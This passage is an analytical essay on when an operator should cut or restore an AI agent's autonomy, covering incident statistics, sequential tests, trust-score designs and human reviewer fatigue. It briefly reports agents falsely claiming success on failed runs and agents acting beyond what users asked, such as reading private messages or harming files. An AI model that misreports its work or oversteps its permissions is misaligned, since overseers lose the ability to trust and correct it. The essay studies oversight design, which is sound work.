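Even if audits are good and nobody hides anything, so that the retailer knows about every wrong refund, it still has to decide whether a bad month means the agent has become worse. Good agents have bad months by chance, so a rule that reacts to every bad month will restrict many good agents.

### Bad months by chance

Take an agent that causes one incident a month on average, which the retailer finds acceptable. If the incidents are independent, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k incidents is

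e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the average. With λ at 1, the chances of zero, one and two incidents are 37%, 37% and 18%, which leaves 8% for three or more. A rule that cuts autonomy at three therefore cuts this agent wrongly in 8% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one wrong cut is 1 − 0.92^12, or 63%.

An agent twice as bad, with λ at 2, has fewer than three incidents in 68% of months and escapes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other:

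| Incidents that trigger a cut | Good agent cut in a given month | Good agent cut at least once in a year | Agent twice as bad escapes in a given month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 97% | 41% |
| 3 | 8% | 63% | 68% |
| 4 | 2% | 21% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4% | 95% |

If one agent in ten is the worse kind, about 70% of the agents whose autonomy the rule cuts at three incidents will be good ones.

More data would help. If the retailer checked only once, after a full year, and cut the autonomy of any agent with 18 or more incidents, it would wrongly restrict 6% of the good agents and miss 9% of the worse ones. But by then a worse agent would have caused about 24 incidents.

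### What distorts a count

These figures assume a steady amount of work. If claims double before Christmas, an unchanged agent averages two incidents a month, and the rule cuts its autonomy in 32% of months. One remedy is to use a rate instead of a count. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes demoting an agent when people correct more than a set share of its outputs within a window of a fixed number of outputs. It also warns that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

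The tasks in the denominator must also be comparable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) keeps a separate record for each type of action and level of autonomy. For example, 1,000 refunds that an employee approved first are weak evidence about refunds the agent pays without approval.

A change in the mix of tasks can raise an agent's error rate even if the agent is no worse at any of them. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.5% of easy claims and 5% of doubtful ones wrong. When a tenth of claims are doubtful, its overall error rate is 0.95%. When three-tenths are doubtful, the rate almost doubles, to 1.85%. Malik avoids this by tracking failures separately for each category of fault, but every category adds another chance of a false trigger. With ten categories, each averaging one incident a month, a threshold of three incidents would wrongly cut the agent's autonomy in at least one category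 in 57% of months.

Counting dollars instead of incidents accounts for severity, but the total is noisier when losses are large and rare. An agent that averages ten $100 errors a month loses $2,000 or more in about 0.3% of months. An agent that averages one $1,000 error a month has the same expected loss but loses $2,000 or more in 26% of months.

Late discovery makes recent work look too good. If audits find only half of an agent's errors within the month, an agent that makes two errors a month shows one incident on average, the same as an agent that makes one error a month and has every error found immediately. The agent's own reports may not help. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks for testing agents, *CURA* (2026) found that 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it declaring that it had failed.

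### How much a clean record proves

A record with no incidents gives only an upper bound on the incident rate. If each task independently has a chance p of an incident, the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After n clean tasks, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the incident rate is no higher than about 3/n.

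For small n the exact bound is slightly lower. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, point out that ten clean approvals, a common requirement for more autonomy, can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. After 1,000 clean refunds, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, the next 1,000 refunds would still have a 95% chance of including at least one incident.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a related distinction between single attempts, which tests measure, and the many attempts an agent can make once deployed. The retailer would need about 58,000 refunds without an incident to be 95% confident that the next 1,000 have at least a 95% chance of being incident-free.

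Counting incidents takes too long to be practical when harms are rare and severe. If the retailer will tolerate one database leak per million claims, it would need three million claims without a leak to show that the agent meets this standard. At 1,000 claims a month, that would take 250 years. If the retailer would notice only half of all leaks, it would need twice as many claims.

A single leak in 100,000 claims also leaves the leak rate uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from about one in two million to one in 21,000. The retailer should still remove access to the database after a leak, because another would do damage and the first revealed a way for it to happen.

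Some designers accept this limit. Taneja and Weber's system sorts actions into 33 classes and always requires approval for 13 of them, even if the agent has a clean record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise concludes that some actions happen too rarely for an operator's own record to justify more autonomy.

Developers' claims of zero incidents need the same scrutiny. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a 0% rate reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean there were no events. A clean record is also weak evidence about new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to bound the chance that the next input causes a failure unlike any seen so far, and to keep testing until that bound is low enough.

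### Tests that allow constant checking

An engineer who checks the figures every day and cuts the agent's limit whenever they look bad has many more chances of a false alarm than one who checks monthly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) warn in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that ordinary statistical tests have highly inflated false alarm rates when people use them this way.

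Sequential tests solve this problem. The classic one, by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares how probable the record is under two specific error rates and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. A one-sided version works like a bet against the agent. Suppose the retailer tolerates one wrong refund per 1,000 claims and wants to detect a rate of two:

1. The evidence against the agent starts at 1.
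2. Each correct refund divides the evidence by 1.001. Each wrong refund multiplies it by 2/1.001, which is almost 2.
3. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, these changes cancel out on average, as in a fair bet. If the rate is lower, the evidence tends to shrink.
4. The chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler could make money on average from a bet that doesn't favour them, just by stopping at 20.
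5. The retailer cuts the agent's autonomy when the evidence reaches 20.

A threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however often anyone checks. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), this kind of guarantee holds when auditors use earlier results to decide what to test next. The calculation automatically accounts for the number of tasks, because every correct refund lowers the evidence against the agent.

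The test is slower to detect small changes. At 1,000 claims a month, it takes eight or nine months on average to detect an agent with twice the tolerated error rate, while the rule of three incidents in a month takes about three months. But the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly cutting a good agent's autonomy over its whole deployment, compared with 63% a year under the rule. It detects an agent with ten times the tolerated error rate in two or three weeks.

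A long clean record can make this test dangerously slow. After 12,000 correct refunds, the evidence is so low that it would take about 22 wrong refunds in quick succession to raise it to 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which new tests keep starting and the first alarm from any of them triggers a response, but this weakens the guarantee. If the retailer started a new test every month, it could expect to wait about 20 months or more for a false alarm, but one would probably come eventually.

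Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method needs no assumption about how losses vary, provided that they have a known maximum. The retailer would use it as follows:

1. Before deployment, test the agent on past claims and calculate a cautious upper bound on its error rate. With 20 errors in 2,000 claims, this is about 1.5%.
2. Choose an increase that isn't worth acting on, say 0.5 percentage points.
3. As audit results arrive, keep updating a lower bound on the error rate since deployment. The bound has to hold at all times at once, so it is more cautious than an ordinary one.
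4. Raise a warning when the lower bound passes 2%.

The method also works when results arrive late or in batches, although the retailer then learns about the problem later as well.

### Betting tests on AI agents

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to single runs of an agent. Its system learns simple warning signs from past runs, such as an agent repeating an action and getting an error. Each sign adds to the evidence that the run needs intervention, and the system intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α.

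In a test on a small model that was fixing software bugs, stopping runs early reduced the text the model processed by 34% and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that should have continued. That may be acceptable for a model that usually fails, but a reliable agent would lose far more good work for every failure avoided. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble past ones, so it may not hold after a model update.

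*CURA* monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen. With the false alarm rate limited to 10%, it caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run would have ended. The actual false alarm rate was 6.6%.

These systems decide whether to interrupt a task, but an operator that wants to cut permissions for months needs evidence about many tasks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026) observed that nobody had yet judged evidence for governance decisions with tests that allow constant checking. The mathematics for a contraction rule exists, but operators have little experience using it.

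### SAFEFLOW's trust score

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, a security design for AI agents, use statistics to decide when an agent may see more sensitive information. The system looks at the agent's last 100 operations and calculates

trust = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + violations)

The extra 1 and 2 come from a Bayesian starting assumption that every level of reliability is equally likely. Operations on more sensitive information carry more weight. If trust passes a threshold such as 0.98, a separate AI model can raise the agent's access by one level. The system evaluates 150, 200 or more operations to raise access by two or more levels.

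Larger changes should require more evidence, but the formula only partly ensures this. If all operations have equal weight, an agent can have at most one violation in 100 operations for the smaller promotion and three in 200 for the larger one. The larger promotion allows a slightly higher share of violations because the starting assumption matters less in a longer record. A better rule would also raise the threshold for larger promotions.

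The score is an average, so it doesn't show how certain the estimate is. After 49 clean operations the score exceeds 0.98, although by the rule of three the violation rate could still be as high as about 6%. An operator could instead require a 95% probability that the agent's reliability is above 0.98, which takes 148 clean operations from the same starting assumption.

After a single violation, SAFEFLOW immediately revokes the agent's access to the level of information it mishandled, without using statistics. This is reasonable for leaks of confidential data, since even one is serious, but it would be far too strict for ordinary refund errors.

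### The Basel traffic light

Bank regulators have used a contraction rule based on counts since the 1990s. Each day, a bank's risk model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

The international standard is in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. More exceptions mean a higher multiplier on the capital that the bank must hold against its trading risk. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates:

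| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more | Chance that a model with twice as many exceptions on average has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 86.9% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 93.4% |
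| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% |

The committee rejected a single threshold because any threshold would penalize some accurate models or miss some inaccurate ones. It made the first response mild instead. With the same capital, a bank with five exceptions can take about 12% less measured risk, and a bank with ten can take 25% less. A mistaken cut in the amber zone therefore does little harm, but a rule that removed all autonomy at five exceptions would do serious harm in one of every nine cases where the model was accurate.

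The size of the first step is also roughly proportionate to the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the model's estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. If losses followed a normal distribution, raising the estimate by about 14% would correct this, and the first step raises the multiplier by 13%. When the agent's estimated error rate rises, the retailer could similarly cut the number of refunds by just enough to keep the expected number of errors the same.

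The original version, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), let supervisors waive an increase in the amber zone if the exceptions were bad luck, but the bank had to prove that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances. The current standard is firmer about the amber zone, where the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement. If a bank can't produce a day's figures, that day counts as an exception, which would also be a good rule for gaps in an agent's log.

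The error rates in the table assume that each day is independent, an assumption that failed in March 2020. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* that nine large US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each in a single quarter as the pandemic hit markets. They also tried several standard risk models on a simple portfolio over the same period, and even the best had six exceptions. This suggests that the exceptions were due more to market conditions than to flaws in the banks' models.

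US regulators excluded the exceptions from 6 to 27 March, which avoided a $3.3 billion rise in capital requirements. Europe's banking supervisor, the ECB (2020), temporarily lowered a different multiplier to offset the increases. Both decisions were probably sensible, but they also showed banks that regulators can relax the rule in a crisis.

The retailer can give all of a bad week's claims to other AI models, as it might with a single disputed claim. If those models make about as many errors as the agent did, the agent probably hasn't become worse.

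### When the developer updates the model

The tests so far treat the record as evidence about an agent that doesn't change. When the developer replaces the model, 10,000 clean refunds show how good the old version was. The retailer gives an untried model full autonomy if it carries the whole record over, but discarding the record loses useful evidence, and a developer could then escape a bad record by releasing an update.

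Replaying old work can help tell a worse agent from an unlucky one. *Soei* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task, based on a fixed set of tests. If replayed tests show that a model upgrade has made results worse, the agent automatically loses a level of autonomy. The Basel rules similarly require a year of test results before a supervisor approves a bank's model. The retailer could run thousands of old claims through the new version in a day, but this won't show how customers and fraudsters will respond to it.

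A past incident should keep counting until the new version handles the same case and similar ones correctly, but past clean tasks could count for less, perhaps a tenth of their number, until the new version has its own record. The 10,000 clean refunds would then count as 1,000, raising the bound on the error rate from 0.03% to 0.3%. A tenth is only a guess, but a developer with many past versions could check how well each version's error rate predicted the next one's.

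### Data that would settle the question

An operator with many similar agents could test whether incident counts predict later harm. It would count incidents for a month without acting on them, then compare the next month's error rates for agents with three or more incidents and agents with fewer. Both months should have a similar mix of tasks, and the operator should use random audits to find errors so that differences in reporting don't affect the result.

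If half the agents average one incident a month and half average two, those with three or more in the first month will average 1.8 in the second, and the rest 1.4. About 650 agents would usually be enough to detect this difference. If only one agent in ten is the worse kind, the second-month averages are 1.3 and 1.1, and the operator would need about 2,300 agents. If the two averages are the same even with many more agents than that, the counts mostly reflect luck, and cutting autonomy based on them would not single out the more dangerous agents.

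Comparing agents by incident count is harder once a rule is cutting their autonomy, because an agent with less autonomy does less work and so has fewer incidents, whatever its quality. If the possible losses are tolerable, the operator could leave autonomy unchanged for a random selection of the agents that reach the threshold and compare them with agents that stayed below it.

This would still show only that ordinary errors predict more ordinary errors. Operators would have to pool records from many more agents to find out whether ordinary errors also predict database leaks. The records would need to include the number of tasks, the model version and the permissions at the time.

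## Whether work is safer after the agent's autonomy is cut

Even if the counts are right and the agent has become worse, cutting its autonomy only moves some of its work to the fallback. Harm falls only if the fallback does less harm on that work than the agent would have.

### The safe fallback in each formula

All the formulas for cutting autonomy assume a good fallback. Grossman and Zhou's investor moves money from the stock into a safe asset, in effect cash. A conservative bandit returns to its baseline policy, which is acceptable by definition. The conformal controller needs a setting at which the average loss stays within the target. If no such setting exists, the controller can keep raising its setting while the losses continue. In Biais and colleagues' contract, the part of the project that the owner shuts down stops causing losses.

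An investor can also move any amount into cash at once, and the last dollar is as safe as the first. A team of human reviewers can't take on unlimited work at once, and its reviews become less reliable as the work increases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds that systems that pause an agent's risky actions for approval treat the reviewer as always available and always reliable.

### People approving commands

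Claude Code falls back on human approval when its automated check has blocked too many actions. Anthropic compared human and automated review in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

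The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

At these rates, human approval lets through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the check it replaces. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the product. The check also did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

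The study also didn't test the situation the rule creates. Its testers encountered the dangerous command without warning, among routine ones. Under the rule, a user whose session has just paused after three blocks has a reason to look closely and hasn't spent the past hour clicking through prompts.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most prompts are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, possibly because a plan describes what will happen, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). These reports can't show how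 many harmful actions reviewers prevented.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who goes back to checking each action when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, serious harm is more likely in manual sessions because of the work being done, and the comparison makes manual approval look worse than it is.

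People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts used plain language, the session was short and about two in five actions were out of bounds, so the participants had more reason to stay alert than a programmer does.

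For another group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and sent ten to participants for approval, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A check can therefore find every problem and still prevent only about half of them if a person makes the final decision.

Reviewers may not notice how badly they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people working with a coding agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. An operator shouldn't judge whether a fallback is safe by how confident its reviewers are.

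### Fewer robotaxis and more human drivers

When a regulator restricts robotaxis, human drivers take over much of the work. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

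Suppose a regulator halved Waymo's fleet for four weeks. Waymo has said its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so they would drive about 8 million fewer miles in that time. If average human drivers drove all those miles instead, Waymo's crash rates imply about 25 more injury crashes. The real number would probably be lower, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home.

Cutting autonomy could still be right if the incidents revealed a larger danger, or if the average no longer applied to the cars on the road. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

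The average can't settle the dispute over California's freeway restriction. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Even a good freeway average wouldn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers at closed lanes. The regulator would need to know how often each drives into a closed lane and how often someone gets hurt there.

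Averages can also hide differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the insurance institute's study found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%. The size of the reduction evidently depends on which crashes and miles a study includes.

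A freeway ban covers far more driving than the conditions in which the cars failed. If Waymo's cars are less safe than human drivers near roadworks but safer on open freeway, the ban prevents some crashes and causes others. Putting specialists behind the wheel, as Waymo does for its freeway tests, avoids much of this trade-off because the car keeps driving and a person can take over. But every car then needs a paid specialist, who may lose focus if they rarely have to intervene.

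### When many agents need a reviewer at once

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that many simultaneous requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

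Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage was an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance.

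A contraction rule can cause a similar surge in review work, because incidents often have a common cause. If a courier's tracking feed fails, refund agents at every retailer that uses the courier may start making mistakes and lose autonomy on the same morning. If one company reviews claims for all those retailers, its staff will suddenly have far more to do.

Suppose one employee can handle 12 claims an hour. If claims arrive at random and take varying times to handle, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

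| Claims arriving per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes |
| 10.8 | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95 minutes |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit |

A small increase in claims can therefore make a busy reviewer too slow for urgent decisions. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, treats human approval as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. If nobody can review an action in time, the system must refuse it. Refusal is a sensible default for a refund, which can wait until tomorrow, but a car stopped at a junction still blocks traffic.

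Overloaded reviewers may also make worse decisions. Turan simulated a person reviewing a coding agent's actions, with the reviewer making no mistakes for the first 25 actions and then becoming steadily less reliable. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the risky ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of actions for review. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, which supports the assumption, but unlike the simulated reviewer, they missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

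If this pattern holds for real reviewers, an operator that demands more approvals after every incident can eventually let more harm through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the workload exceeds that limit, the operator has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. A contraction rule should likewise reduce the number of actions if there aren't enough people to review them.

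### What the operator gives up

Low autonomy also slows work when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the adopters may have been more productive anyway. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed changes in the morning. If each command had needed approval, the agent would probably have spent most of the night waiting.

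Cutting an agent's autonomy can also remove safety benefits. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. A rule that counts only the agent's incidents leaves out the harm the agent prevents.

### Matching the fallback to the failure

A cut reduces expected harm only if

Σ n × (a − f) > 0

where the sum runs over the different kinds of task. For each kind, n is the number of tasks that move to the fallback, a is the agent's average harm per task and f is the fallback's. The harm from delays and wrongful refusals belongs in both averages.

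In the earlier example, the refund agent got 0.5% of easy claims and 5% of doubtful ones wrong. Suppose employees get 1% of easy claims wrong, because the work is dull, and 2% of doubtful ones. With 900 easy claims and 100 doubtful ones, the retailer could expect these results:

| Who decides | Wrong refunds per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| The agent decides everything | 9.5 |
| Employees decide everything | 11 |
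| Employees take a random half | 10.25 |
| Employees take only the doubtful claims | 6.5 |

Cutting the daily spending limit would slightly increase the number of errors, because it is roughly like giving employees a random share of the claims. Sending employees only the doubtful claims would prevent almost a third of the errors. The overall averages would mislead the retailer, because they make the agent look better than the employees and don't show that doubtful claims are the one kind it should hand over. The spending limit is still useful as a cap on fraud.

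How safe the fallback is also depends on what the employees do. Someone who decides a claim from the courier's records may catch an error that they would miss when approving the agent's proposal. After repeated blocks in Claude Code, it may be safer to keep the automated check running and remove only the permission the agent keeps trying to use. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends making actions reversible so that people don't have to catch every mistake in advance. Only 20% of developers in the study logged or audited agents' actions, so many teams probably lack the records to compare an agent with its fallback.

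Cutting an agent's autonomy might be worthwhile even if it increases harm in the short run, provided it makes the developer more careful. The operator should then count the extra harm as a drawback of the incentive, and check that the developer does become more careful.

### A trial of the cut itself

An operator with many agents could test whether cuts help by randomly assigning each agent that reaches the threshold to one of three groups. Agents in the first group would keep their autonomy, those in the second would need approval for every action, and those in the third would lose only the kind of task that went wrong. Auditors who don't know which group a claim came from would then measure the harm per incoming claim, including harm from delays and from refusing valid claims, no matter who handled the claim.

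With the error rates above, the auditors would need to check about 600 doubtful claims in each group to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 2%. If they sampled from all claims instead, they would have to distinguish an error rate of 0.95% from one of 0.65%, which would take about 14,000 claims per group, or more if error rates differ between retailers.

The reviewers should have a realistic workload, because a trial that restricts only two agents won't show what happens when a hundred lose autonomy together. The operator could vary how many restricted agents share a reviewer, and plant known errors to see how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic could run a simpler version with sessions that reach three blocks in a row, pausing half of them for manual approval and keeping the rest under the automated check. That would test people on their own projects just after a warning, when the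 rule depends on their review.

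## Whether autonomy recovers, oscillates or stays at zero

Even a justified cut can last too long or end too soon. Some restricted agents were only unlucky, and others had a fault that someone has since repaired. The retailer needs a rule that restores autonomy to those agents but not to agents still making mistakes.

### AgentCap's trust score

*AgentCap* is useful to work through because its formula is short and complete. The system checks each tool call that an agent wants to make and keeps a trust score for the agent, which starts at 0.8. A refused request counts as an anomaly, and so does a completed call that the operator's software labels as anomalous. The score changes as follows:

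after an anomaly: new trust = 0.7 × trust

after a normal outcome: new trust = trust + 0.01 × (1 − trust)

One anomaly lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.56. Each normal outcome then closes 1% of the remaining gap to full trust, which is 1, so it takes 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8.

Suppose that a constant share p of outcomes are anomalies, and ignore for now the thresholds at which the agent loses permissions. At an average trust of T, the expected gain per outcome is 0.01 × (1 − p) × (1 − T) and the expected loss is 0.3 × p × T. Trust settles where the two are equal:

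T = 0.01(1 − p) / (0.01(1 − p) + 0.3p)

Average trust is 0.77 when 1% of outcomes are anomalies and 0.39 when 5% are. An agent keeps its starting trust of 0.8 on average only if at most about one in 121 outcomes is an anomaly.

When an agent's trust falls below 0.3, AgentCap revokes all its permissions and isolates it in a sandbox. Even a fairly good agent will eventually have enough anomalies close together to trigger this. If anomalies come at random, an agent with a 1% anomaly rate will last roughly 9,000 outcomes on average, or about a month at 300 calls a day, and one with a 5% rate will last a little over 100.

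Refusals can also lower an agent's trust and so lead to more refusals. AgentCap's example policy for a bank requires trust of at least 0.8 to send money. Suppose an agent has trust of 0.56 after one anomaly. If it tries to pay a genuine bill, it is refused and its trust falls to 0.39. If it tries again, its trust falls to 0.27 and it goes into the sandbox. The agent could avoid this by first completing 79 normal calls, but these could all be balance checks, which are weak evidence that it will pay the right people.

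The paper tests 23 configurations, changing one setting at a time. The agent reached the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial always went through. Changing the recovery rate from 0.005 to 0.05 made no difference, probably because the anomalies came in a row and left the agent no time to recover. But in a mixed stream of work with 5% anomalies, average trust would be 0.24 at the slowest recovery rate tested and 0.76 at the fastest.

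The test shows that AgentCap contains an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but not how often a mostly reliable agent would lose its permissions over thousands of calls. This is a concern because AgentCap sometimes refuses legitimate calls, for instance when the agent has skipped a required earlier step.

### Why a rule can swing too far

A rule that adds up past errors can overshoot if it acts on old information. Suppose business has grown, so the refund agent always uses its full daily limit, and it makes one wrong refund a week for every $1,000 of that limit. At $5,000 it makes five a week, and the retailer wants three. Each week the retailer uses audit results that are two weeks old to adjust the limit, lowering it by a fixed amount for every wrong refund above three or raising it by the same amount for every one below.

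| Week | Limit with steps of $100 | Limit with steps of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $4,600 | $3,000 |
| 4 | $4,220 | $1,500 |
| 6 | $3,920 | $2,000 |
| 8 | $3,690 | $3,500 |
| 10 | $3,520 | $4,125 |
| 12 | $3,390 | $3,375 |

With $500 steps, the limit reaches the right level after two weeks, but the retailer is still reading audits from when the limit was $5,000 and keeps cutting. By the time the good results arrive, the limit is far too low, and then it rises too far. With fresh audits, $500 steps would bring the limit down smoothly. With steps above about $618, the swings would grow until the limit hit zero or its ceiling. With steps below about $148, the limit never overshoots, but the slower correction allows more wrong refunds. Over the 12 weeks, the agent makes about 49 with $100 steps and 37 with $500 steps.

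Constrained reinforcement learning has the same problem, but there the delay comes from the learner, which needs time to change its behaviour after the penalty per safety violation changes. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explain that this penalty usually depends on the sum of past violations, so it keeps rising for as long as harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling fast. It therefore peaks just as harm gets back to the limit, and then pushes harm much lower than necessary. The learner gets less reward until the penalty has come down, and then starts taking too many risks again.

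Their remedy comes from control engineering, where it is called PID control, for "proportional, integral, derivative":

λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest increase in harm

The excess is harm minus the limit, and the three constants set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does, which dampens the swings. The derivative term raises the penalty when harm is increasing, even if harm is still below the limit. It ignores decreases, so it never slows an improvement. The sum is still needed because a small excess could otherwise persist forever.

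Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The usual rule overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. For a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, adding the proportional term eliminated the oscillation without much loss of reward. Making the usual rule react faster also eliminated the oscillation, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the robot learned the task less well. Adding the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

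Later work found the remedy less reliable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compared the rules using four learning algorithms on two tasks with simulated cars. PID control broke the safety limit less often than the usual rule in seven of the eight comparisons, but sometimes only slightly (for example, 62% of the time instead of 68%). Their own rule, which estimates outside disturbances and tightens the limit gradually from the current level of harm, did better than PID in all eight. On one task, removing the gradual tightening raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%.

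An operator that can bear more harm at the start could similarly lower an agent's permissions in stages. But even in the best result from these comparisons, the rule exceeded the limit 29% of the time, so none of these rules would be good enough for a limit that must never be exceeded.

PID control also has more settings to get right. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several safety limits at once, only a narrow range of settings kept harm reasonably close to the limits. An operator that tracks wrong refunds, leaks and wrongful refusals separately could have the same problem.

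Regular cycles in the work can keep an oscillation going. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, studied systems like those that bid for advertising space, where demand changes between day and night. The learner typically relies on its own estimate of harm, while the penalty responds to measured harm. If the difference between estimated and measured harm rises and falls at the right frequency, it can drive the oscillation, much as a child pumps a swing by standing and squatting at the right moments. In Baelde's test, PID control suppressed most of these sustained oscillations but recovered little of the lost reward. Using the same estimate for the learner and the penalty prevents the oscillations, but any bias in the estimate then becomes a permanent error in the level of harm.

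These experiments concern systems that learn while the penalty changes. A retailer that buys an agent usually gets a fixed model, which responds to a new limit immediately. The agent's autonomy would oscillate mainly because audits arrive late, which also weakens the conformal controller's guarantee. Faster audits would therefore help the retailer more than a more sophisticated formula.

### An agent that can't earn its way back

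AgentCap grants a permission only if the agent is not in the sandbox. A sandboxed agent can't produce any normal outcomes, and AgentCap refuses each request it makes, which lowers its trust further. The paper describes no procedure for release, so under the design as written, the agent stays in the sandbox until someone resets it by hand.

An investor whose account has fallen to its floor is stuck in the same way, because Hsieh's condition then permits no exposure.

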